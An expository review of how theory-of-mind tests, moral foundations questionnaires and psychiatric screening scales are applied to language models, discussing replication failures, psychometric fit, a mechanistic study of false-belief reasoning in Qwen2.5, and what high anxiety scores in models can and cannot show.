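In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), Quesque and Rossetti argue that most of the classic tests don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They propose two criteria for tests that do. The mentalizing criterion requires that people can pass only by inferring a mental state, rather than by a simpler process such as a learned association. The nonmerging criterion requires them to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own. False-belief tasks and Strange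 Stories meet both criteria. The Eyes test doesn't, because people can match a facial expression to a word without working out what the person believes, so it may not measure theory of mind at all.

Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, tested these criteria by giving five measures to 207 adults with an average age of 19. Most of the correlations were very weak. The strongest was between Strange Stories and a test of false beliefs about other people's beliefs, as expected from the criteria. But a task about moving geometric shapes, which fails the criteria, loaded on the same factor as those two. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that all three tasks involve following a character through a narrative. Language models could do well on all three because they learn from enormous numbers of narratives.

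"Theory of mind" is therefore probably a jingle, a single name for several abilities. Scores on different theory-of-mind tests may well correlate more strongly among language models than among people, but that would be weak evidence of a single ability, because larger models tend to do better on most tests.

### What toddlers' eye movements show

Toddlers who struggle with spoken questions may still show what they expect by where they look. In 2007, Southgate and colleagues reported that 25-month-olds looked toward where a person with a false belief would be expected to search. This suggested that children understand false beliefs about two years before they pass the Sally-Anne task.

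Later attempts to replicate the finding have mostly been discouraging. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate it in two experiments. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, worked with two of the original researchers and kept as close as possible to the original materials. They tested 160 toddlers and found no evidence that they anticipated the person's actions at all. The method depends on that anticipation, so it may not have tested the toddlers' understanding of beliefs.

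ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of 47 laboratories, started with the simpler question of whether toddlers and adults distinguish knowledge from ignorance. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues showed 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months an animation in which one character chases another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The fleeing character hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees this or is away, and then enters the tunnel. The researchers recorded which exit participants looked at while waiting for the chaser to come out.

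As predicted, adults looked toward the correct hiding place more when the chaser knew where it was. According to Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, toddlers looked toward the correct hiding place in both conditions, but more when the chaser was ignorant. A toddler who ignored what the chaser knew should have looked there equally often in both.

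The animations may explain this odd result, since the chaser was away for longer in the ignorance condition and the sequence of events may have been too demanding. The adults' results show that the method can detect sensitivity to knowledge, but we can't tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or struggled with this task. The study also didn't test false beliefs, so it can't settle whether Southgate and colleagues were right.

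### Language models take the tests

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a well-known study in which Michal Kosinski gave false-belief tasks to 11 models. Some tasks resembled Sally-Anne. In others, a character found an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model had to say what she believed was inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks to reduce contamination. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

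Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tasks don't measure it in people. Tomer Ullman replied that we can accept a test as valid for people and still be sceptical of a model that passes it, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025). Kosinski's conclusion depends on the tasks working the same way on models as on people, which Ullman denies.

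Ullman supported his reply by making small changes to the tasks that removed the false belief. If the bag is transparent, for instance, the character can see the popcorn and won't be fooled by the label. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but often answered the altered ones as if the character were still mistaken.

False-belief tasks seem to underestimate young children and overestimate models. A three-year-old may understand beliefs but fail because of the task's other demands. A model has little trouble remembering a short story, but it may pass without understanding beliefs, because the story resembles stories in its training data or because a word gives the answer away. Even if Bloom and German are right that success is informative in a child or a chimpanzee, it may not be in a model.

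Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a word of this kind. They tested two families of open models on 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees the move or doesn't. The last sentence of each passage stopped before naming a location. It either mentioned a belief, as in "Dave thinks the book is in the", or said only that Dave "looks for" the book. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two locations.

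Before instruction training, only two of the models, Olmo2 7B and Olmo2 13B, did better than chance when Dave had a false belief, and only if the sentence contained "thinks". With "looks for", they usually chose the object's true location. But "thinks" also made models more likely to choose the old location when Dave had seen the move and so had a true belief. A model that always chose the old location after "thinks" would get every false-belief question with that wording right without tracking what Dave saw, but would get every matching true-belief question wrong. Researchers therefore need to report results for both kinds of question.

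Olmo2 13B, the best performer, also made mistakes about the character who moved the object. She always knows where it is, but the model's answers about her depended partly on whether Dave had seen the move. Later training greatly improved this model's answers to the false-belief questions that used "looks for", so finished models may not have the weakness found in earlier versions.

### Adults fail altered versions too

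Strachan and colleagues gave a battery of theory-of-mind tests to people and models. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. The researchers also found that adults sometimes fail altered false-belief tasks, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, but nobody concludes from these failures that those adults lack a theory of mind.

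A critic who relies on altered stories therefore needs to give them to people too. If people get 95 percent right and a model gets 40 percent, the model is probably solving the original stories in a different way than people do. If people get only 60 percent right, the alterations may have made the stories confusing. Hu and colleagues add that deliberately tricky stories can test general reasoning more than theory of mind, which would be Bloom and German's objection applied to a model's failures.

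The results of newer tests vary widely. Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached adult level on questions about what one person believes another believes, and exceeded it on some of the most deeply nested ones. On ExploreToM, a test by Sclar and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 9 percent correctly and Llama 3.1 70B none. Sclar and colleagues searched for difficult stories, so these figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary ones. Newer models may also do much better. *CogToM* (2026) compared 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task. The models' performance varied considerably, and their pattern of results differed from that of humans.

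Bloom and German's point that theory of mind includes more than false beliefs also applies to models. Two-year-olds can take account of what a parent knows before they pass the false-belief task, while models can pass it and still do badly at using what others know. Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to choose an action based on them. Lupu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Decrypto, a communication game in which players need to consider what their teammates and opponents know. The models did worse than both people and simple programs that compare word meanings.

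### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Suppose a person and a model observe the same action, and each infers a mental state from it. Some researchers ask whether they infer the same state, which is a question about behaviour, while others ask whether they use the same process to infer it, which is a question about computation.

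Two systems can give the same answers by different computations. A program could store the answers to every multiplication problem up to 100 × 100 and look them up, and it would give the same answers as a person who works them out. Kosinski's and Strachan's results support the claim that GPT-4 gives human-like answers on standard tests. Ullman's results suggest that models reach these answers differently from people, which is compatible with that claim.

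However, Ullman's evidence is also about behaviour. Altered stories test how far the match between people's answers and a model's extends. If people pass an altered story and the model fails it, as the lookup program would fail at 101 × 7, researchers infer that the computation differs. Passing is weaker evidence that the computation is the same, because a model can pass every story tried so far and still fail the next one. Companies may also train their models on published failures, which would improve the answers without necessarily making the computation more human-like.

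Comparing a model's computations with a person's is even harder because psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states. People might apply a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or infer a mental state directly from visible features of behaviour. A model could match one of these accounts and not the others.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

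Sahin and colleagues studied the computation directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether the model has machinery specifically for beliefs, relies on memorised stories, or uses a more general process. They gave it three kinds of task:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
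- **Photograph:** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob then moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Code:** A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each task, a record of the past no longer matches the present. Each task also has a version in which the record is up to date. In these versions, Alice watches Bob move the truck, the photographer takes the picture after the change, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so both names refer to the changed list.

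Qwen processes text in 48 layers. Each layer has 40 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the word the model is currently processing. To find out what a head contributes, the researchers saved its output at the end of one prompt and substituted it at the end of another. They then measured

effect = (L(predicted) − L(original)) with the swap − (L(predicted) − L(original)) without it

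L is the logit, the model's raw score for an answer. "Original" is the correct answer to the prompt that receives the swap, and "predicted" is the answer expected if the head carries the information in question.

Suppose in the first prompt the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing, so she expects to find it on Elm Avenue. In the second, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches, so she again expects Elm Avenue. If a head encodes only the answer "Elm Avenue", copying its output from the first prompt into the second should change nothing. If it encodes that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output should push the model toward Juniper Lane, where the truck started in the second prompt.

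The heads with this second effect were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 carried the answer. When the two prompts differed in both respects, the heads' effects were very close to the sum of their effects in the two simpler comparisons (correlation 0.98). The model therefore seems to combine two steps, one that registers whether the record is out of date and one that retrieves the old or new location.

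The same heads were important in all three tasks. The researchers scored each of the 1,920 heads on how strongly it signalled an out-of-date record in each task, then correlated the scores between tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photograph and code, and 0.76 between belief and photograph. If the model had separate machinery for reasoning about minds, belief should have correlated less with photograph and code than those two did with each other.

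A head could still carry different information in different tasks, so the researchers also tested whether the signal itself transfers between tasks. They took 22 heads that signalled out-of-date beliefs and calculated a direction for each task from the heads' average outputs on out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a similar method for sycophancy. Adding a task's direction to the heads' outputs should push the model toward the other answer. The table compares each direction's effect on a task with the effect of that task's own direction.

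| Task being tested | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from questions about photographs changed the model's answers about Alice's beliefs slightly more than a signal taken from questions about beliefs. When the researchers assigned the same signals to the wrong attention heads, the effect almost disappeared. Transfer to the photograph and code tasks was weaker, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the heads for their role in the belief task.

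### What a shared mechanism leaves open

Qwen's results illustrate Bloom and German's first objection. A system can answer the false-belief question by checking whether a record is out of date and then looking up the old value or the new one. Success therefore doesn't require a process used only for minds. It doesn't require memorised Sally-Anne stories either, since Python programs contain no characters. Sahin and colleagues accept that the model could be using a very abstract template that fits all three tasks.

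Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on how people reason about beliefs. In brain imaging studies, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many neuroscientists conclude that people have specialised machinery for thinking about minds, although some dispute this. If people do have such machinery, Qwen gives human-like answers by a different computation. But the psychologist Josef Perner has argued that children come to understand false beliefs as part of a general concept of representation, which also covers pictures. On his view, a system that understands beliefs should use the same machinery for beliefs and photographs. The overlap with code is harder to fit into his account, because a copied list doesn't obviously represent anything.

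The experiment also doesn't rule out belief-specific processing in Qwen. The correlation of 0.76 leaves about 43 percent of the variation in the heads' effects on the belief task unexplained by their effects on the photograph task. Some of this may come from noise or wording, and some could be specific to beliefs. The researchers also swapped outputs only at the last word of the prompt. By then, the model may already have computed that Alice couldn't see the truck move, a step that could involve reasoning about what people perceive. Prakash and colleagues have found a signal in language models that depends on whether one character can observe another's actions.

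It is also unclear how far the results generalise, because the stories came from three templates and each involved only one change. The researchers repeated some of the analyses in Gemma-2-27B and got similar results, but both models are small and old by current standards. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) provides some evidence about more complex beliefs. It found that models store a belief about another person's belief in the same internal "slot" as a simple belief, which also suggests that they reuse general parts.

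A story with two mistaken characters would be a harder test. Suppose Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Bob last saw it on Juniper Lane, and it is now on Oak Street. A signal that a belief is out of date wouldn't distinguish Alice from Bob, so the model would also need to keep track of who saw what. Sahin and colleagues recommend such tests. Researchers could then look for heads whose removal makes the model confuse Alice's belief with Bob's but doesn't stop it from telling apart two photographs taken at different times. Finding such heads would be evidence that some of the model's processing is specific to beliefs.

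## Moral questionnaires whose structure is disputed

Unlike false-belief tasks, questions about moral values usually have no correct answer, so researchers judge a moral questionnaire by whether people's answers group as the theory predicts and whether the scores predict anything else. Many studies of language models use questionnaires from moral foundations theory, and psychologists have disagreed about the structure of these questionnaires for more than a decade.

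### The theory and its 30 items

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues proposed that moral judgement grows out of a few innate intuitions, or foundations, which each culture develops in its own way. The original five are care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers both disgust and the sacred. Care and fairness are called "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three are called "binding" because they hold groups together. American liberals tend to score higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations and lower on the binding ones.

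The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-30, has six items for each of five foundations. For half of the items, people rate how relevant something is when they decide whether an act is wrong, such as "Whether or not someone was cruel", from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). For the other half, they rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history", also from 0 to 5. The score for a foundation is the average of its six items. No item is reverse-keyed, so a habit of agreeing raises all five scores.

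### Whether people's answers form five factors

In the questionnaire's original validation study of 34,476 people, a five-factor model fitted better than the alternatives, but its CFI, a measure of fit, was 0.82, well below the usual threshold of 0.95. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) list later attempts with the full questionnaire, none of which achieved a CFI above 0.91. They then built a new model on British data and tested it in four existing datasets totalling 11,496 people.

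Care and fairness remained intact. Purity split into sanctity (chastity and God's approval) and a narrower purity (avoiding disgusting or unnatural acts), and loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and close groups. Authority lost two items and became mainly about hierarchy. The new model has these seven foundations, plus a broad individualizing factor and a broad binding factor that affect the items directly. Two more factors separate the relevance items from the agreement items, and another runs from left-wing to right-wing answers. The last factor captures high ratings on everything, which could reflect strong moral concern or acquiescence.

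| Sample | CFI, five factors | CFI, new model |
|---|---|---|
| British students and residents | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Visitors to a website on moral psychology | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Americans, 2014 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Americans, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Chinese students | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The new model is much more flexible than the five-factor model, with 232 parameters estimated from the data instead of 100. Zakharin and Bates also re-estimated the loadings in every sample, so the replications support the arrangement of the factors more than the exact loadings. The evidence for seven foundations in particular is modest. In the data on which they built the model, the two extra foundations raised the CFI by 0.02, while the broad and general factors raised it by about 0.10.

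Other data suggest fewer than five factors. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch 20-item version of the questionnaire to 1,496 students in Ghent. They could not fit five factors because fairness and purity were too highly correlated. A three-factor model had a CFI of 0.72, and Cronbach's alpha for the five scales ranged from 0.41 to 0.53. They advise against using this version.

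*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) includes Norwegian MFQ-30 data from 1,282 people. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. After correction for unreliability, these become about 0.97 and 0.90 to 0.96. The correction may overshoot, because alpha can understate the reliability of a varied set of items, but the five scores seem to measure little more than two distinct things. A habit of agreeing with items can't be the main reason for the high correlations, since it would also have raised the correlation between fairness and authority, which is only 0.08. But two factors aren't enough, since a two-factor model fitted slightly worse than the five-factor one in Zakharin and Bates's British sample.

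### The revised questionnaire and the rival theories

The theory's developers published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, in 2023. People rate each of its 36 new items from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). It has six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Equality and proportionality replace fairness. Someone who thinks everyone should have the same income and someone who thinks hard workers should earn more both care about fairness, but they disagree about what it requires. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that liberals scored higher on equality and conservatives on proportionality, a difference that a single fairness score would hide.

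The six-factor model of the MFQ-2 fits well, with a CFI of 0.98 according to *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*. The developers' data came from 25 populations, but only from people educated enough to answer online. Part of the good fit may come from the wording, since three of the six equality items are slight rewordings of the claim that society would be better if everyone had the same amount of money. The MFQ-2 also still has no reverse-keyed items.

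Critics object to moral foundations theory itself as well as to its statistical fit. Curry and colleagues, who explain morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, argue that purity and care aren't distinctively moral, that the theory merges kinds of cooperation that should be separate, and that it omits others, such as heroism. Zakharin and Bates also cite studies in which people's foundation scores changed over time and followed their political attitudes instead of causing them. If that is right, "foundation" is the wrong word for what the scale measures, even if the scale measures it well. The scores still help predict how people vote after researchers account for demographics.

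### What a five-spoke chart can mean

Researchers often present a model's scores as a chart with one spoke for each moral foundation. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, drew such charts for 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. They used the MFQ-30 and described it correctly. They averaged ten answers to each item, then averaged the six items for each foundation.

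Researchers can calculate five averages whether or not there are five traits. An exam can have separate marks for algebra and geometry even if one ability explains both, and a teacher can still use the marks to see how well a pupil did on each topic. The chart is likewise a fair summary of how a model answered five groups of questions. To read it as a profile of five values, researchers would need evidence that the items in each group belong together, which is weak for people and mostly missing for models.

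The averages can also hide differences that matter. Suppose one model answers 5 to the two loyalty items about country and 2 to the four about family and other groups, while a second model answers 1 to the country items and 4 to the rest. Both score 3.0 for loyalty. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a perfectly regular chart, which makes its values look balanced.

Andersen and Dichas encountered this last problem when they gave the Norwegian questionnaire to six small open models. They scored each item from the probabilities the model gave to the digits 1 to 6, then added up the six items for each foundation. Three models failed an attention check that 92 percent of the human sample passed, and some of these had human-looking averages because their answers were flat. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed 99 percent of the time with the ordinary scale but 30 percent when 1 meant the highest rating,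 so it was probably responding to the digits themselves. For the other two models, reversing the scale roughly halved a measure of their distance from the average Norwegian. Andersen and Dichas could not test whether the factors found in humans appear in these models, because they asked each item in a separate conversation.

### Personas, countries and languages

Costa and colleagues also had each model answer as 100 different personas. They call a model morally robust if it gives the same rating when it gets the same persona and question again, and they found Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 33 times as robust as the least robust models. The gap is small on the 0-to-5 rating scale, where the average standard deviation was about 0.01 for Claude and 0.30 for the least robust models. The robustness measure would rise without limit as the temperature approached zero, and it doesn't show whether a model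 would give the same answers if the questions were reworded. Changing the persona had a larger effect, which varied much less between models, with average standard deviations of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had six open models answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, 50 times for each combination of model and country, and concluded that the models flatten moral differences between cultures. His method section wrongly lists the questionnaire's six foundations as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The MFQ-2 has no liberty scale and divides fairness into equality and proportionality. He probably scored the answers correctly, because his appendix prints the right items and his results use the right names, although the appendix labels the authority scale "Care".

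The results have two more serious problems. Münker reports the mean absolute difference between people's answers and the models', and some of the values exceed 4, the largest possible difference on a scale from 1 to 5. They may be sums over several scales, but readers can't tell from the printed values how far the models were from people. He also writes that most tests found no significant difference between the country personas, but in his own table, about 70 percent of the tests he could calculate are significant at the 5 percent level. The models could still understate cultural differences, since a significant difference between personas may be smaller than the difference between people, but these tests don't show that they do.

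*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024), an earlier study, lists the six foundations correctly. Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages and found that their profiles varied with the language. The models may have picked up the values of the people who write in each language, or they may be worse at moral questions in some languages. The results in *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) give reason to take the second explanation seriously. Farid and colleagues compared 13 open models' judgements of moral dilemmas with those of people who speak each language. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They also used the moral foundations questionnaire, but put the results in an appendix because they doubted that models' direct answers to psychological questionnaires are reliable.

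### Whether the scores predict what models do

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough check in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, the MFQ-30 along with a 22-item test of sexism and an 8-item test of racism. The sexism test separates hostile attitudes to women from "benevolent" ones, such as the belief that men should protect women. The researchers presented each item in a separate conversation and repeated the whole procedure five times.

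They first measured how often a model's answer stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. For the MFQ-30, the results were:

| Change | Share of answers unchanged, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Item reworded with the same meaning | 0.41 to 0.85 |
| Order of the answer options reversed | 0.40 to 0.72 |
| "Your answer:" changed to "Your answer?" | 0.61 to 0.97 |

Rewording the questions also changes people's answers, and most models were about as consistent as a sample of 144 Americans. Reversing the answer options changed the models' answers more, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers to the sexism test. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate.

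The scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Across models, sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, benevolent sexism with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism with fairness at −0.37. All three correlations have the predicted sign, but none reaches the value of about 0.48 needed for significance in an ordinary two-sided test with 17 models. A tendency to agree with items could also produce the correlation between benevolent sexism and respect for authority, because most items in both scales are worded in the same direction.

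Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in three tasks:

- **Sexism:** The models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations. The researchers counted words that people stereotypically use for each sex, such as "confident" and "warm".
- **Racism:** The models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were white or Black. The researchers compared how prosperous the recommended neighbourhoods were.
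- **Morality:** The models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the foundation in question, and it agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time.

After Jung and colleagues excluded one model that couldn't follow the instructions, every correlation between a test and its task was either weakly positive or negative. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worse on the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, but a request for a reference letter doesn't.

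The tasks also have weaknesses. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" in a letter about a woman adds to the count while "his work" in a letter about a man does not. Some of the measured sexism therefore reflects grammar. In the morality task, the models barely differed. They favoured fairness in 59 to 71 percent of the dilemmas, and a single model's figure often changed by several points between runs, so even a good questionnaire would have had trouble predicting how the models ranked.

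That excuse doesn't apply to the housing task, where the models differed widely. The gap in favour of white users was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, on an index that combines seven measures such as income and unemployment. Larger models generally had bigger gaps but lower racism scores on the questionnaire. This may be partly because a small model that can't tell Chicago's rich neighbourhoods from its poor ones can't steer white users towards the rich ones. Even so, a company that used the questionnaire to choose the less biased model would generally have chosen the one with the larger gap.

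### The case for a rough comparison

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) defends moral foundations theory as a way to compare models. Instead of the questionnaire, he used 116 short scenes, each showing someone violate one foundation (for example, a student copying answers in an exam). He had 21 models rate how wrong each violation was and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. Most companies' larger and newer models were further from the human average than their smaller and older ones.

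Kirgis also found that models strict about one binding foundation tended to be strict about the others, as the theory predicts. But care and fairness were not strongly correlated, and care was correlated with authority and purity, which are binding foundations. The evidence therefore supports half of the human pattern, though Kirgis calls the results preliminary.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the foundations correspond to clearly separable directions in models' activations. This shows that models distinguish betrayal from cruelty or disgust as topics, as anyone who has read about the theory can, but not how much weight they give each foundation when advising someone.

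Researchers can compare two versions of a model item by item without assuming that the questionnaire measures five factors. If they give both versions the same items, with several wordings and both orders of the answers, and the score on every loyalty item drops by a point, something about the model's answers has changed. They could then look for the change where it would matter to users, such as in the advice the model gives to someone whose brother has broken the law.

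## Psychiatric diagnoses applied to language models

Moral questionnaires place people along a scale. Psychiatric ones usually add cut-offs, and a score above a cut-off suggests that someone may have a disorder. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 19 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire on which 15 or more counts as severe. This score does not establish that the model is severely anxious, because psychiatrists disagree about what such a label refers to even in a person, and the researchers who set the cut-off had tested only human patients.

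### Diagnoses as agreed categories

American psychiatrists diagnose disorders with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which lists the symptoms required for each one. Because blood tests and brain scans can't identify most of these disorders, committees of experts agreed on the lists, largely so that different clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis. Reification is the mistake of treating a category agreed for practical use as a thing that exists in the patient and causes the symptoms. For example, "She can't sleep because she has depression" is partly circular if insomnia was one of the symptoms that led to her diagnosis.

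Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued in 2010 that reification, or treating diagnostic categories as if they were real entities, had held back research. Scientists recruited patients by DSM category because funders and journals expected it, so their studies were poorly suited to showing that the categories were wrong.

Depression is a loose diagnostic category. The DSM requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so 227 different combinations of symptoms qualify. Two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. In 2015 Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse counted 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 depressed patients, using a slightly longer list of symptoms.

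Diagnoses also overlap. Trouble sleeping, tiredness and poor concentration count towards both depression and generalised anxiety disorder, whose main feature is excessive worry. In a large American survey published in 2005, about 45 percent of people with a disorder in the past year met the criteria for more than one.

Some researchers would therefore replace the categories with dimensions. They measure how severe each symptom is and group the symptoms that tend to occur together, which puts much of anxiety and depression on one broad dimension. Borsboom and others have proposed a network account, in which symptoms cause one another. For example, insomnia makes someone tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate at work, and the resulting worry keeps them awake. On this account, the symptoms of depression can occur together without an underlying condition that causes them all.

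Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that a diagnosis can be useful to clinicians even if no natural boundary separates it from other disorders or from health. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure above a fixed level, although the risk rises gradually, because they need to decide whom to treat. A doctor who diagnoses depression similarly knows how long the episode may last and which treatments have helped, because researchers have followed and treated many people with the diagnosis. Nobody has done this for models with high depression scores, so the argument from usefulness doesn't yet apply to them.

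### What a score on a screening test means

The GAD-7, on which Gemini scored 19, is a questionnaire about how often someone has been bothered by seven problems over the past two weeks, including uncontrollable worry, irritability and being too restless to sit still. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and totals of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of the mild, moderate and severe ranges. The total is an estimate of how likely a disorder is, and a clinician still has to interview the patient before making a diagnosis.

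The test's developers checked their cut-off of 10 against interviews with 965 American patients in primary care. The cut-off correctly identified 89 percent of those with generalised anxiety disorder and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the rest. About 8 percent of the patients had the disorder. Among 1,000 similar patients, 71 of the 80 with the disorder would score 10 or more, but so would about 166 of the 920 without it. Only about 30 percent of the high scorers would have generalised anxiety disorder, although some of the others would have a different anxiety disorder.

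To make the same calculation for language models, researchers would need to know how common the disorder is among them and how often the test is wrong. They can't find out, because no accepted interview shows which models have the disorder. The label "moderate anxiety" therefore describes where a model's score falls on a human scale, but not how likely the model is to have an anxiety disorder.

A test's validity also depends on who takes it. Khadangi and colleagues also used the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which clinicians give to women who have recently had a baby. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 22 out of 30, well above the cut-off of 10 for possible depression.

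### Questions about sleep, appetite and the past two weeks

Four of the nine items on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire concern sleep, energy, appetite and unusually slow or restless movement. A model has no body, so it could truthfully answer "not at all" to all four. Even with the worst possible answers to the other five, it would then score 15 out of 27, below the severe range, which starts at 20. If the model instead reports bad sleep, its answer describes an imagined person.

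A researcher could also adapt the items, perhaps by replacing tiredness with shorter or less careful answers. That might be worth measuring, but it would be a new test, and the old cut-off would no longer apply. The problem is larger for some anxiety tests. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) used the STICSA, a 21-item questionnaire with 11 items about bodily symptoms such as a racing heart.

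The time periods in psychiatric questionnaires are hard to adapt to language models. A two-week period, for example, helps a doctor distinguish a lasting problem from a passing one. Khadangi and colleagues replaced phrases such as "over the past week" with references to the model's recent interactions with users. But they began each later experimental session in a new conversation, without transcripts of the others, so the model probably had access to no recent interactions except the session itself.

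A researcher could get closer to the original question by sampling a model's ordinary conversations over two weeks and counting how many contain expressions of worry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a similar check, in which negative emotion in everyday use came almost entirely from failed tasks.

In the network account, a disorder is a set of symptoms that keep one another going. In a person, for example, a bad night's sleep can cause the next day's worry. If a researcher asks a language model each item in a separate conversation, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did, no answer can affect another, so a high total would not show such a network.

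### High scores as role-play

A model might score high because it is playing a distressed character. It might have learned a pattern of anxious language that, once a prompt triggers it, also changes how the model handles unrelated questions. Or it might be in a state that functions somewhat like distress does in people. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model, but they predict different things. If the model is role-playing, its score should change with the character it is given.

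Khadangi and colleagues explicitly gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the role of therapy client. They asked the models open questions of the kind therapists ask, then had them answer about 20 questionnaires in the same role. Claude declined, saying that it had no feelings to report. Scores also depended on the format of the test. ChatGPT's extended-thinking mode scored 12 on the GAD-7 when given the items one at a time and 0 when given them all at once, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's score rose from 15 to 19 with the same change.

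The scores also did not relate to each other as they do in people. People who score higher on neuroticism tend to worry more. All three families of models scored fairly low on neuroticism, but Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 76 and 80 out of 80 on a worry questionnaire.

In a later experiment, the researchers varied the interviewer's manner over 100 sessions. They also counted the emotional themes in each answer, such as shame, and the technical ones, such as training and constraints.

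| Interviewer's manner | Average GAD-7 score | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Reflects and reframes answers, as in cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declines to engage with feelings | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.74 |

An average of 0.04 over 25 sessions amounts to one point in total. The models identified the GAD-7 in every session, so recognising the test can't explain the contrast. Interviewers also influence people's answers, but a clinic could not use a screening test on which nearly everyone scored zero with one interviewer and in the moderate or severe anxiety range with another.

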